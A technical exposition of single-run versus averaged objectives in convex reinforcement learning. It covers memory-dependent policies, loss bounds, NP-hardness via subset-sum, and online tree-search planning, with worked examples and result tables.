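For the averaged objective, the best policy may have to be random, and memory does not help. For the single-run objective, Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal. They also prove that if the best memoryless policies all have to randomise in a given state, those policies do strictly worse than the best policy with memory. Such policies randomise only because they have no record of what the agent has already visited.

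An optimal policy may need to depend on more than the current state and time. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) consider an agent that starts in one of two side states with equal probability. On every second step it passes through a middle state, where it chooses the next side state. The objective is minus the sum of the squared frequencies of the side states, which is highest when the frequencies are equal. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin in the middle state and scores −0.153. No policy that depends only on the state and the time scores above −0.1435, because it cannot correct for the random start. A policy that also uses the starting state, and alternates from there, scores −0.140.

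Mixture policies, which Frank-Wolfe returns, can do even worse on a single run. If the agent chooses both visits itself, an equal mixture of "always X" and "always Y" has average frequencies of ½ and ½, which give an averaged objective of 0.693, but every run has an entropy of 0. Converting the mixture into one stationary policy gives a coin toss at each visit, which leaves the averaged objective unchanged but raises the single-run objective from 0 to 0.347.

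### How much the averaged policy loses

The loss shrinks if F acts on the pooled frequencies of n independent runs. Let d_n be these pooled frequencies, and suppose that F changes by at most L times the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. For a concave F,

best possible score on n runs
≤ best averaged objective (Jensen's inequality)
≤ score on n runs of the policy that is best on average + L × E[distance between d_n and d].

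The averaged policy therefore loses at most the last term, which falls as 1/√n. Mutti and colleagues state the bound as

4LT √( 2|S| log(4T/δ) / n ),

where T is the length of a run and δ the allowed probability of failure. With 3 states, 6 steps, δ = 0.1 and one run, this is 138L. But F never differs by more than 2L between two distributions, so the bound says nothing until n is about 4,700. It is looser than it needs to be. A frequency with mean d(s) has a variance of at most d(s)(1−d(s)) across runs, and adding up the typical deviations gives a loss of at most L√((|S|−1)/n). In the same example this is 1.41L for one run and 0.14L for 100. Neither bound covers unsmoothed entropy.

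Mutti and colleagues also measured the loss directly in three very small MDPs. They compared the policy that is best on average with the policy that is best for a single run, using 1,000 runs for each.

- In an exploration task with three states and runs of 6 steps, the single-run policy visited all states equally often on every run, for the maximum entropy of log 3 = 1.10. The averaged policy randomised in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.
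- In an imitation task with runs of 12 steps, the expert spent a third of its time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy matched this exactly on every run, while the averaged policy missed it on some.
- In an investment task with runs of 5 steps and CVaR at α = 0.4, the single-run policy chose between safe and risky assets according to how earlier investments had turned out. It performed significantly better than the averaged policy, which could not react to them.

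The single-run policy was bound to do better because the comparison used the measure it maximises. The tests show that the loss can be large in simple problems, but not how often it is large in realistic ones.

### The history as the state

A Bellman equation returns if the state is the whole history h of the run so far. The agent earns nothing until the end, when it receives F(d_run) as its only reward. For a run of T steps,

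V(h) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(h followed by a, s′),

where s is the last state in h, and V(h) = F(d_run) once the run is over. In the example with two visits, the history "X" has a value of 0.693, because the agent can choose Y, and the same holds for the history "Y".

This is an ordinary MDP, so a deterministic policy is optimal and the plan stays optimal when the agent replans partway through a run. The best continuation depends on the agent's own past but not on other branches, because F is computed only from the current run. The past also matters for expected utilities of the return, which are single-run objectives too, but there a single number, the reward so far, summarises it.

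The drawback of using histories is that their number grows exponentially with the length of the run. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 80¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁹ of them. Without discounting, the order of visits has no effect on F, so the agent can store how often it has visited each state instead of the full history. For 100 visits to 3 states, there are only 5,151 possible sets of final counts. Counts make long runs manageable when there are few states, but the number of possible counts still grows quickly with the number of states.

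Santos and colleagues use this idea with discounting. They add to the current state a running occupancy, a table in which each visit at time t adds γᵗ to the entry for that state-action pair. They show that stopping after H steps adds an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, or 0.0002L for γ = 0.9 and H = 100. The table is easy to update but does not reduce the number of states, because visits at different times have different weights and their order can be recovered from the table. Santos and colleagues state that every history has its own table for every γ between 0 and 1, but this fails for some values, such as γ ≈ 0.618, where one visit at time 0 has the same weight as visits at times 1 and 2 together. These exceptions are harmless, since two histories with the same table and the same current state have the same future.

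### Why no shortcut is likely

Santos and colleagues prove that the single-run problem is NP-hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target.

An agent passes through four states in a fixed order. The states carry the numbers 4, 6, 9 and 15, and the agent includes or skips each one. The objective is −(sum of the included numbers − k)², where k is a target total. (With discounting, the proof rescales each number to cancel the weight γᵗ.) The objective is a smooth concave function of the visit frequencies, and its maximum is 0 exactly when some subset of the numbers adds up to k. For k = 21 the agent can include 6 and 15. For k = 20 no subset works, and the best score is −1. An algorithm that solved every single-run problem efficiently would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem efficiently.

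The averaged objective is easy to optimise in the same MDP. Including each number with probability 20/34 gives an expected sum of 20 and an averaged objective of 0. But the sum varies so much between runs that this policy's single-run score is about −87.

The objective depends on a single total, so a recursion that tracks the sum so far solves the problem when the numbers are small. For 50 numbers below 100, the table has at most about 250,000 entries, although there are 10¹⁵ subsets. The proof makes the problem hard only by using numbers with many digits, which also make the slopes of F very large, and it does not show that single-run entropy is hard.

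Mutti, De Santi and Restelli gave a proof for entropy in 2022, using a chain of reductions from the logic problem 3SAT. One step assumes that averaging the action probabilities of the best policy with memory gives the best policy without memory, which is not true in general. Suppose the agent at the junction can also take an action that leads to a third state, Z, with probability 0.9 and to X and Y with probability 0.05 each. The best policy with memory still chooses whichever of X and Y the run has not visited. Averaging its actions gives a policy that chooses X or Y with equal probability and scores 0.347, but a memoryless policy that always takes the new action scores 0.658.

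Learning the transition probabilities adds less difficulty than planning. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, assume that the agent can plan exactly. If F is known, the agent's total shortfall over K runs is of order T²|S|√(|A|K). This is worse than the best rate for ordinary rewards, √(T|S||A|K), but the average shortfall per run still falls as 1/√K.

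### Planning during the run

An agent on a single run needs good actions only for the history it actually experiences. Santos and colleagues therefore plan online with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that several game-playing programs use. Before each real step, the agent builds a tree of possible futures, starting from its current state and running occupancy, by repeating four operations:

1. It follows the tree from the root, choosing actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and samples the next states from a simulator.
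2. When it reaches an action not yet in the tree, it adds that action.
3. It finishes the run with a simple policy, such as random actions, and computes F on the frequencies of the whole run, including the real steps already taken.
4. It updates the average score of every action it passed on the way.

The agent then takes the best action it has found and starts again from the state it lands in. As the number of repetitions grows, the choice converges to the optimal action.

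Santos and colleagues tested the method with γ = 0.9 and 4,000 repetitions per step. They compared it with random actions and with the stationary policy that is best for the averaged objective, which they computed with a standard solver. The table gives the average loss over 10 runs, where lower is better. In the adversarial task, the loss is the highest of three possible costs.

| Task | Random actions | Best averaged policy | Tree search |
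|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Entropy, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial costs, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

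Tree search had the lowest loss in every task except imitation in Taxi, where it tied with the averaged policy. Its entropy result in Taxi was nearly the best possible, although the gain was small. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, but at γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry 65% of the weight. Even a run that never repeats a state-action pair has an entropy of only 3.25, compared with log 3,000 = 8.01 for an even spread over all pairs. The loss is scaled from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single pair, so a run without repeats has a loss of 0.59, the same as tree search.

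The method requires a simulator, and the table of running occupancies becomes impractical when there are many states and actions. The comparison also leaves out policies with more compact forms of memory. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli suggest several, including a window of the last few states, a recurrent neural network, and a fading visit count that shrinks every entry by a constant factor at each step and adds 1 for the current state. In their three-state version of the two rooms, a window of two states is enough, because the agent only has to know which side it came from. In their river example, where the agent struggles to swim upstream, any window shorter than the whole run loses some performance.

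### When the average is the right target

One can object that a single run is often the wrong unit to judge. An agent that explores to collect training data pools many runs, so it doesn't matter whether each one is balanced. The example in which the agent chooses both visits shows how far this objection holds. The table gives the expected entropy of the pooled visits.

| Runs pooled | Mixture of "always X" and "always Y" | Fair coin at each visit | One visit to each in every run |
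|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.541 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.693 |

With 100 runs, the choice hardly matters, and the averaged objective is much easier to optimise. But the number of runs has to be large relative to the number of states. If visits are independent and spread evenly, the expected entropy falls short by about (|S|−1)/(2n) after n visits, which is 0.05 for 1,000 states and 10,000 visits. The shortfall can be larger because visits within a run are usually not independent. In the mixture, for example, the second visit adds nothing because it always repeats the first.

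When the agent has only a few runs, memory helps across runs as well as within them. Mutti and colleagues (2023) show that n runs in sequence are equivalent to one run n times as long, so the best policy is again deterministic and uses the whole history. The same holds for parallel runs if the copies of the agent can see each other's states, but the number of joint states is then |S|ⁿ, or 160,000 for four copies and 20 states.

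If the copies cannot communicate, randomness becomes useful again. Suppose two copies of an agent share a policy and make one visit each. If the policy is deterministic, both go to the same state and the pooled entropy is 0. If each copy tosses a coin to choose between two states, they go to different states half the time, for an expected entropy of 0.347. Giving each copy a different policy, as De Paola and colleagues did for parallel exploration, achieves 0.693 without communication.

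For imitation, the single-run objective can be the wrong target. Suppose an expert visits only X on half of its runs and only Y on the other half, so its average frequencies are ½ and ½. An agent that reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly has a squared distance of 0.5 from that average on every run. An agent that visits X once and Y once on every run has a distance of 0, although the expert never behaves that way. Under the averaged objective, both agents match the expert perfectly. To favour the faithful agent, the designer has to compare each agent's distribution over whole runs with the expert's, which neither objective does.
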